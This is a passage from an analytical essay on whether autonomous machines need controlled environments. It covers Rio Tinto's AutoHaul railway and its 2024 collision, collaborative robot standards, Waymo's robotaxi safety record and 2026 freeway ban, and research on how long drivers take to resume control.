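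The code also calls for controls that make an autonomous operation at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be expected to be, even if communications fail. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires estimating how safe a manned operation would have been at the same mine. Human drivers in mines also work under traffic rules. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026, covers traffic plans and haul road design for mobile machinery in general. The comparison should therefore be with a well-run manned mine that also has good roads and rules.

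### A railway across open country

AutoHaul, the driverless railway of the mining company Rio Tinto, has much less control over its surroundings. It carries iron ore across the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Chris Jackson, writing in *Railway Gazette International* in November 2019, described a network with 1,700 km of track between 16 mines and four ports. The first driverless train ran in July 2018, after a period in which drivers supervised the self-driving trains from on board. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running unattended.

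Nobody could fence the whole line as a metro operator would, and public roads cross it. In *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, Hughes (2022), a signalling engineer at Rio Tinto, counted 47 active crossings on the driverless routes. Hughes wrote that a loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and needs more than 700 metres to stop.

Rio Tinto focused on the places where the public can get onto its railway. Laser scanners monitor the active crossings. If a crossing is blocked, the signalling system shortens the distance the approaching train is allowed to travel, so that it stops before the crossing. Cameras switch on as a train approaches, and controllers in Perth can view the images.

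Hughes noted that when a driver sees a car on the crossing, the attempt to intervene is "rarely successful". The train is too heavy to stop in time. A laser scanner at the crossing can be useful even if it doesn't see as well as a driver, because it can detect a stranded car while the train is still several kilometres away, too far for the driver to see it. In one case, a truck stayed in the detection zone too long, and the train stopped about 55 metres short of the crossing.

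Hughes acknowledged that dust, vegetation, wildlife, the sun and even the crossing's own reflective barriers cause problems for the lasers. Neither the system nor a driver could prevent a collision when a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train arrives. Only a bridge or an underpass would prevent that, and Hughes listed this "grade separation" as one of the possible next steps.

Removing the driver also meant replacing many smaller checks. Trackside detectors still look for overheated axle bearings and dragging equipment, but there is no driver to respond to their alerts. Instead, the train stops automatically if equipment is dragging, and is limited to 40 km/h until the next stopping point if a bearing is hot. If an impact sensor on a locomotive goes off, a controller reviews the video before deciding whether the train may continue.

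Jackson also found people working at both ends of the journey. In 2019 drivers still handled the trains at ports and in coastal yards. A set-up driver prepared each train, left the cab and switched on automatic operation from outside. Rio Tinto had also turned some drivers into rapid-response teams stationed around the network. They went out to stopped trains, made minor repairs, and either reset the automation or drove the train back by hand.

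### When a recovery goes wrong

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless AutoHaul train ran into stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives but hurt nobody, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*.

The fullest account is the Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024), which represents one side of a dispute. The union says a loaded driverless train had snapped in two the previous evening, leaving 222 wagons on the main line. A crew took away the front part, and a relief locomotive waited nearby to collect the rest. Controllers used a recently introduced command, the "on-site override", to let the locomotive approach.

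Signalling normally keeps a train out of a stretch of track that another train occupies. A recovery locomotive has to enter that stretch, so it needs an exception, which relies on a driver on board to stop short of the wagons. The union believes a controller sent the command for this exception to the wrong train, a loaded driverless one approaching from the south, and that this train ran into the back of the wagons because nobody was on board to notice the mistake. A supervisor was supposed to check each of these commands before it was sent.

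By the union's approximate times, a mayday warning of a potential collision went out about 13 minutes before the impact. The union doesn't explain why nobody stopped the train in that time, which seems to me the most important gap in its account. If the times are right, either the controllers didn't know which train was the danger, or they knew and couldn't stop it.

Rio Tinto said that nobody had been in the vicinity, while the union said that six workers had narrowly escaped. Both statements may be consistent with the facts, because the workers were at the north end of the wagons and the impact was at the south end. An AutoHaul train is about 2.4 km long, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, so 222 of its roughly 240 wagons would have separated the workers from the impact by about two kilometres. The union objects that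 a crew could equally have been working further along the train.

The cause remains unconfirmed. In the rail safety regulator's early description, reported in *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, a recovery train hit the train it had gone to retrieve, which doesn't match the union's version. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cited a newspaper report that Rio Tinto had suspended the override during the investigation, and quoted the company as saying it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and its procedures were safe. The union took the suspension as an admission, but a careful company might suspend a procedure it only suspected was at fault. The national accident investigator did not take up the case, and the regulator was still working on it when Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR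 still on case* appeared.

If the union is right, the equipment that keeps trains apart worked until a person allowed an exception, and the failure was in allowing it.

### Factories

A conventional industrial robot works behind a fence. The fence keeps people away from an arm that could crush them, and the fixtures inside hold each part in a known position, so the robot rarely encounters anything unexpected. Opening the gate triggers an interlock that stops the robot. Where parts have to pass in and out, a light curtain stops the robot when a person breaks one of its beams.

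People load the parts, clear jams, repair the robot and teach it new movements. For repairs, a technician cuts the power and locks the switch so that a colleague can't restart the robot by mistake. For teaching, the technician may have to stand inside the fence while the robot moves. Its speed is then limited to 250 mm per second, and the technician holds an override switch that stops it instantly if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

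ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also covers robots that share space with people. Its 2025 revision incorporated material on these robots from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The revision refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because the danger depends on the whole task, and even a slow, low-force arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

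Two methods do most of the work of the missing fence. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The required distance is roughly

$$S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s$$

plus margins for measurement error. Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the time it takes to react, and $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the time and distance it needs to stop. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The person could walk 0.64 metres in that time and the robot would travel 0.25, so the robot has to begin its stop when the person is still about 0.9 metres away. Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, which is why a quick stop helps more than a slow approach by the robot.

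The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it mild. ISO/TS 15066 gave force limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand, about the weight of a 14 kg object. Engineers use light robot arms, rounded edges and low speeds to stay below such limits.

Neither method needs somebody standing by to take control. The safeguards protect the worker beside the robot, who has no duty to supervise it. But a robot that slows down whenever anyone comes near gets less done, which offsets some of what the company gained by removing the fence. A company that wants a heavy arm to move fast will probably still put it behind a fence.

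### Where the driver's work went

These cases are good evidence that a sufficiently controlled environment can remove the need for a person ready to take over within seconds. Thousands of kilometres of metro run unattended, and AutoHaul had run more than 30 million driverless kilometres by 2022, according to Hughes. People are still needed to decide who may enter, maintain the wiring and gates, and fetch the machine when it stops.

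This work usually allows more time than instant fallback does. A rapid-response team can take an hour to reach a stopped train. But mistakes in this work can be just as dangerous, and they may stay hidden longer. A wiring mistake made in the Yokohama car in or before 2013 injured people in 2019. Automation also tends to bring people and machines together at the worst moments, because crews enter a driverless area mainly when something has already broken. The separation between them then has to be lifted in a controlled way, through an interlocked gate, an isolated zone or an override. I expect a large share of the remaining risk to lie in these moments, although two accidents can't establish that.

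It is much harder to say whether all this is safer than manned operation. For metros, many of the relevant figures are held privately. More than 100 transport operators share data in benchmarking groups run from Imperial College London, but Imperial's *TSC Newsletter March 2026* (2026) notes that what it publishes from them is anonymised. Even with the figures, a simple comparison would mislead, because driverless lines tend to be newer and to have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not there is a driver.

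AutoHaul has the same problem, because Rio Tinto upgraded its level crossings as part of the project and the upgrades would have protected manned trains too. Shaun Robertson of Rio Tinto told Jackson that the biggest single safety improvement came from ending drivers' long car journeys to remote places where crews changed over. A count of train accidents would leave out this benefit.

Manned trains in the same region also have collisions. In March 2024 a driver at a BHP yard in Port Hedland ran into a stationary ore train at low speed. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) reports that the driver had been under stress and sleeping badly. AutoHaul can't have these problems, though the controller who sends it commands can. We can infer almost nothing about the rates from one collision on each side. The national figures don't help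 much either, because Hughes gives 244 level crossing collisions across Australia in five years but not the distance that the trains covered. Even if AutoHaul had had no crossing collision in 30 million km, Kalra and Paddock's method would show with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about one per 10 million km.

A fairer test would compare accidents on the same line before and after it stopped using drivers. Cities converting old metros, as Madrid is with Line 6, could run this test if they fitted platform doors a few years before removing the drivers and published accident figures for each stage.

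## Do driverless taxis show that open streets are manageable?

Metro operators and mine owners can keep most of the public away from their machines, but a taxi company has to pick people up on streets where other people drive, walk and cycle. If driverless taxis work there, that is evidence against the claim that autonomous systems need a controlled environment, though how strong the evidence is depends on what the claim means.

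A strong version of the claim that driverless cars need controlled environments is that somebody must rebuild the streets, or clear them of other people, before the cars can use them safely. A weak version is that the cars can use the streets as they are, but only in places and conditions that the company has selected, mapped and tested.

The strong version looks false for city streets. Waymo says it gives over half a million rides a week on surface streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), and nobody closed or rebuilt those streets for it. The weak version holds up much better, since Waymo still runs only inside limits it chose and regulators approved. Those limits may not be enough, though. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction,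 on roads where it had permission to operate.

### How a company sets and widens its limits

A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) usually starts with a map. Waymo's cars rely on high-definition maps, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The company draws a geofence around the area it has mapped, then sets limits on road type, speed and weather.

In California, the company needs permission for each of these steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires it to test with a driver in the car, and then without one, before it carries passengers commercially. Car-sized vehicles need at least 100,000 test miles before that last step, according to a legal summary at Inside Global Tech. That is less than a two-thousandth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to assess deaths, so the DMV has to rely mainly on other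 evidence when it grants the permit.

A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviews passenger safety. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated safety plan that covered a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. A company can also receive permission to operate in an area well before it offers service there. In November 2025 the DMV opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, which had not announced when most of those places would get cars (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025)).

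Waymo moved onto freeways slowly. The utilities commission allowed it to carry passengers on them in March 2024, but for some time its cars used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. That April, a robotaxi returning to its depot came to a closed road in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that the only other route was the freeway, which the robotaxi couldn't take without a human driver. Five more robotaxis and some human drivers also got stuck there.

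Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September 2026. In the Bay Area, riders could then travel 45 miles on US 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport, according to Police1. But by November 2026, Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

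New climates have been difficult too. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix, a desert city, and later expanded to much wetter cities such as Atlanta and Miami. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall shows that Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps while engineers worked on a permanent one. Narrowing an ODD is probably the fastest safety fix a taxi company has. Passengers lose their ride in bad weather, which is acceptable for a taxi but would be much harder to accept for a car its owner depends on.

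Tesla is aiming for a much wider domain. It doesn't build detailed maps of each city as Waymo does, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long promised cars that can drive themselves almost anywhere. The version that a driver supervises already works in many places, but Tesla has been far more selective about where its cars run without one. It launched its Cybercab in Austin, and NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Tesla wants to do without such limits, but it too has started its driverless car in a chosen place. Nobody has yet shown that a driverless taxi can do without these limits, though they may not be permanent.

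### How safe the cars are inside their limits

The most detailed crash study comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driving with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that a federal order requires companies to file, and compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

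Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

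Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A year earlier, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The cars may have improved, but serious crashes are so rare that chance or a different mix of cities could also explain a difference of a few percentage points.

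One objection to the study is that Waymo's employees wrote it and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash counts more easily because the reports go to a federal regulator. The Los Angeles Times analysed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. This analysis supports the trend, but it isn't an independent comparison with human drivers.

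The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers often scale up the human figures. A common American estimate is that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo's 82% reduction relies on a correction of this size, the reduction would still be about 74% without it. The average driver is also a low standard in some ways, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. But careful drivers would need a serious crash rate one-twentieth of the average to match a car with 95% fewer serious crashes. Some group of drivers may achieve that, but a benchmark would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

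Driverless taxis drive some of their miles empty, a problem that gets less attention. With nobody inside to injure, an empty car would have a lower injury rate even if it crashed as often as other cars. Airbag deployments depend much less on how many people are in the car, so the large reduction in deployments suggests that empty miles explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

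The study shows little about deaths. Even 56.7 million miles without a death would, by Kalra and Paddock's method, rule out only death rates more than about five times the American average. The study also shows little about freeways, because its data end ten months before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public.

The remaining crashes include some that a fence would have prevented. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reported daylight, clear weather and a dry road. In a case like this the company has to rely on the car to see the child and brake, and the crash figures suggest that its cars usually do this well.

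Crash rates also leave out harms that don't involve a collision. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including cases where cars blocked emergency crews or failed to yield to pedestrians. City leaders in Austin said Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials said police officers often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

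That reply is fair, but the number of rides isn't a good measure of this kind of harm. If a stalled car delays an ambulance by two minutes, a patient may die, and crash statistics wouldn't include the death. Human drivers also block ambulances, and there seems to be no good benchmark for how often. The crash record is therefore strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people on city streets within their operating limits, but only weak evidence about their total effect on public safety.

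### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes goes back to April 2026. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six cases from that month in Phoenix in which a car failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove past it into a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

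Elliot Slade was a passenger in a car that went through a construction zone in May with police behind it. He told CBS News that the car sped up and that he expected to die.

Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered construction zones. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the taxis' return on 29 July.

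The fix did not work well enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's next recall documents describe eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, although Potter dates that event to 5 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

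The other incident the DMV cited happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. A Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) adds that the patrol was clearing debris, that several officers had to block the car with their vehicles, and that the patrol had no contact with Waymo during the incident.

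On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order became public on 17 November. The department's spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)), although it may revoke a permit over an imminent hazard. According to Freedom Bunker, rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 gave it the power to impose such targeted restrictions. The order has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the department decides whether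 they may return to freeways.

Waymo went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets. It stressed that nobody had been hurt on US 101, kept its surface-street service running and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one over the closed lanes and one after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for police directions on 6 November. As of 30 November it was still working on a fix for the closed lanes, and the freeway trips had not resumed. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

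### When the road changes inside the boundary

US 101 was inside Waymo's permitted area the whole time, but a road crew can turn a familiar lane into a construction site in an hour. Excluding construction zones from the ODD works only if the car recognises them, and failure to do so was part of the problem in the April and May incidents. Keeping a car out of temporary conditions takes much the same perception as driving it safely through them.

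Better information can help with some of these cases. If a road authority publishes its planned closures, the company can put them on the map, which might have prevented the incidents in Phoenix. California's 2026 rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, according to Sierra Daily News. This is a mild form of what Floridi calls enveloping, and it costs far less than a fence. But debris on a freeway isn't planned, and the officers who respond may not have time to notify a taxi company.

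Freeways are in one sense the most controlled roads Waymo uses, because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or intersections. But they also rely on cones, signs and patrol cars to keep order, and these protect road workers only if drivers understand them. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that speed makes every mistake more serious, and that communication delays make remote help less useful at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 310 metres in ten seconds. A road with fewer surprises can still be harder for a driverless car if the remaining surprises are more dangerous and leave less time to respond.

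The incidents were also clustered. At least 15 of the 24 that Waymo reported in its two filings on closed lanes happened on just three days. This is to be expected when cars run the same software, because a layout that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. Human drivers usually don't repeat one another's mistakes in this way. Shared software also makes a fleet's good record less reassuring, since thousands of cars may have the same weakness that has not yet shown up on the road.

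Repeated fixes have been a problem elsewhere too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

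None of this supports the strong version of the claim for city streets, where Waymo's taxis still run. The question is still open for freeways. Waymo may find software that handles closed lanes reliably, or road authorities may have to mark closures so that cars can detect them more easily. It would also help to know how many freeway miles the taxis drove over the period of those 24 incidents, because human drivers enter closed lanes too.

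### Whether a car with remote help is driverless

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, doubts that robotaxis are what people were promised. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he recalls that a "self driving car" originally meant one with no driver on board and no remote driver giving it control inputs. People also expected that a family could own one and send it anywhere. Companies instead offer a taxi service that relies on people the passengers never see. Some of them answer the cars' requests for advice, and others earn about $20 for a job such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Because the service only looks as if it runs without people, Brooks hesitates to say that it has overtaken his old predictions.

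Brooks thinks Waymo has a chance of success and that only Waymo and its rival Zoox matter in the United States. His key measure is the human intervention rate, because it will determine whether the services can make money. His example of what happens when too many cars need help at once is the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, when Waymo's staff fell behind on requests from cars at dark traffic lights.

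If a fleet blocks intersections when nobody answers its requests, it depends on the people who answer them. The usual reply is that giving rare advice isn't driving, just as an air traffic controller doesn't fly the aircraft. This seems right about the word "driving", but it doesn't answer Brooks's point about dependence.

The intervention rate is a good measure of cost but a poor measure of safety by itself. A company can lower it by programming its cars to request help less often, whether or not they have become better at handling the situation. Waymo said after the blackout that it would let its cars act more decisively at dark signals, which should reduce requests but might also remove a useful check. The rate also omits failures that the car doesn't detect. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it, so it could drive between the cones at speed and still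 have an intervention rate of zero. Regulators would need to count these undetected failures alongside the requests, but usually only the companies have the data to do so.

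## Can a driver or pilot take over in time?

A Waymo passenger can't take the wheel if the taxi enters a closed lane, but many other automated cars, and all airliners, keep someone at the controls to take over. Whether that person can do so in time depends mostly on how much warning they get and how hard the situation is to understand. In experiments, drivers who get a clear warning at least nine seconds before a hazard generally cope. People who have to notice the problem themselves do much worse, and even a trained crew can fail if the machine is in a confusing state when it hands over control.

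### From the alert to a stable car

To take over, a driver must notice the alert, look up, work out what is happening on the road and choose a response. They must also get their hands and feet into position before they can steer or brake, and they must then keep the car stable.

Researchers usually time only part of a takeover. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define take-over time as the interval between the alert, or the hazard itself, and the driver's first intervention. Several of the experiments they reviewed count a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or 10% pressure on the brake pedal as an intervention. A driver can do either before checking the mirrors or seeing what caused the alert, so the first intervention is weak evidence that the driver has the car under control.

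A quick response can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues note that short take-over times typically occur in urgent situations, and that in some studies drivers who responded fast braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to deal with a hazard after automated driving. They did worse than people who had been driving manually. Some left their lane, and accelerations were two to three times as high.

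### Why automation makes the job harder

In the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That includes taking over when something abnormal happens, which is often the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants.

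Operators get less practice under automation, so their manual skills fade, especially their sense of how large a correction to make and when. Without that sense, they may overcorrect and set the plant oscillating, then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused the oscillation. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator needs more skill than usual when taking over, because something has probably already gone wrong.

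The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

She was equally doubtful about asking people to watch for rare faults. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for faults, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm fails. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

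Mica Endsley, an American engineer, made a related argument about situation awareness, by which she means perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it. When the system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley later described an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

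A driver probably takes months to lose much skill, but one who picks up a newspaper can lose track of the traffic within a minute. Regular practice helps with lost skill but does much less for awareness, which the driver has to rebuild at every takeover.

In reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that engineers try to eliminate variability in how people perform, although few of their own solutions would work without it. This is a fair criticism of the accident record, which omits crashes that drivers prevented by correcting the car's mistakes, but it doesn't change how much time a driver has to take over.

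Bainbridge's argument is also weaker for machines that can stop. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but said somebody has to stabilise a system such as an aircraft in flight. A car falls in between, because it can nearly always stop, but not always in a good place.

### How long drivers take

Most experiments on takeovers have studied urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long people take when there is no hurry, such as when a car is due to leave the motorway. In a simulator, they had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the automated system, and prompted them to take control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

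Drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson warned that a lead time of 7 seconds, as used in some studies of emergencies, could make people swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic. He and Stanton want designers to allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average one.

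The driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, since nothing dangerous was happening and they may have been finishing a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis of 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds, but drivers took longer when they had more time available. The researchers distinguish between a driver's ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so.

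The table gives the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available, compared with shorter | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
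| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each. The delay from holding a device is also uncertain, because a statistical model combining all the studies estimates it at only about 0.6 seconds in a typical urgent takeover. Age made no consistent difference.

These averages are of limited use for judging safety, because the drivers who crash are usually the slowest ones. A driver who has fallen asleep could take far longer than anyone in these experiments, and the averages exclude participants who never responded.

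Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The rest used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so some people may feel less need to hurry. Most studies also tested the same people more than once, which probably made them faster. The volunteers came to a laboratory to respond to takeover requests, whereas a commuter may not have had one for six months. An hour-long experiment also can't measure the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

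### An early warning on a test track

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested takeovers in a real car on a test track near Gothenburg. Their 48 participants, all Volvo employees, drove behind another car for 30 minutes, until that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead.

Fifteen participants used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 believed the car was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat was controlling it. Of these 33, 17 received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would have reached the balloon car, and 16 received it 18 seconds before.

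Nobody hit the balloon car. Both groups took about the same time to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation, but the drivers with the earlier request braked sooner, before the obstacle came back into view. They also responded earlier than the drivers with cruise control, who did slightly better than those with the later request.

Pipkorn and colleagues think the design of earlier simulator studies explains much of the difference from their own results. Those studies usually gave the alert just as the hazard appeared, so drivers coming out of automation had to find the wheel and pedals while drivers in the manual group already had their hands in place. On the test track, the request came at least 6 seconds before the balloon car reappeared, so drivers could get ready first.

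An earlier experiment by Victor and colleagues used the same scenario with a near-perfect assistance system that the driver had to supervise. The drivers received no warning, and about a third of them crashed. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The two experiments differed in both the driver's role and the warning, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The results do suggest that a distracted driver with a clear warning may be safer than a supervising driver with none.

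None of the 33 drivers crashed in the test-track study, which is encouraging, but with so few drivers the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence). The participants also knew that a takeover request could come at any time.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a Level 3 car should return control to its driver. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, and an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised it to 130 km/h.

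The sequence runs as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand" when it is approaching a situation that it can't continue through. This may be a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks or bad weather. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else switches off.
2. The system keeps driving while the driver prepares to take control.
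3. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Except in a severe failure, this may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand.

The driver can override the system at any time.

At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres during those 10 seconds. That is probably further than its sensors can reliably detect a small object on the road, so the driver can't be the main protection against one.

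The regulation lists a load falling from a truck as an unplanned event. If one lands 100 metres ahead and stays there, the car, travelling at 36.1 metres per second, will reach it in 2.8 seconds, about the average take-over time in the experiments. To stop in that distance, the car has to brake at $36.1^2/(2 \times 100) \approx 6.5$ metres per second squared. Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent the collision, and the system must then perform an emergency manoeuvre itself.

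A Level 3 system therefore has to handle emergencies and keep driving for another 10 seconds after recognising that it is near its limits. The driver takes over more to continue the journey, for instance through roadworks, than to prevent an immediate crash. Someone who has been reading can much more realistically do that. The arrangement works only if the system recognises its limits, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do at closed freeway lanes.

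### Why carmakers withdrew their Level 3 systems

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both stopped offering Level 3 systems in their cars in 2026. Mercedes temporarily dropped Drive Pilot in January. It had been the only system for private cars in the United States that let drivers take their eyes off the road, as Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then left Personal Pilot L3 out of the revised 7 Series.

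BMW's reasons were limited customer benefit and low demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Buyers in Germany paid about €6,000 for a system that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG adds that it didn't work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. Mercedes's system could go up to 95 km/h. In 10 seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 264 metres at 95 km/h, so the limits made a handover easier, but customers could seldom use the systems.

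None of this shows that drivers failed to take over, but *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) argues that BMW had only "managed rather than solved" the handover problem, and that the system's narrow operating conditions and price kept it a novelty. *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (TimesLIVE, 2026) reports that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, shelved its Level 3 programme over costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

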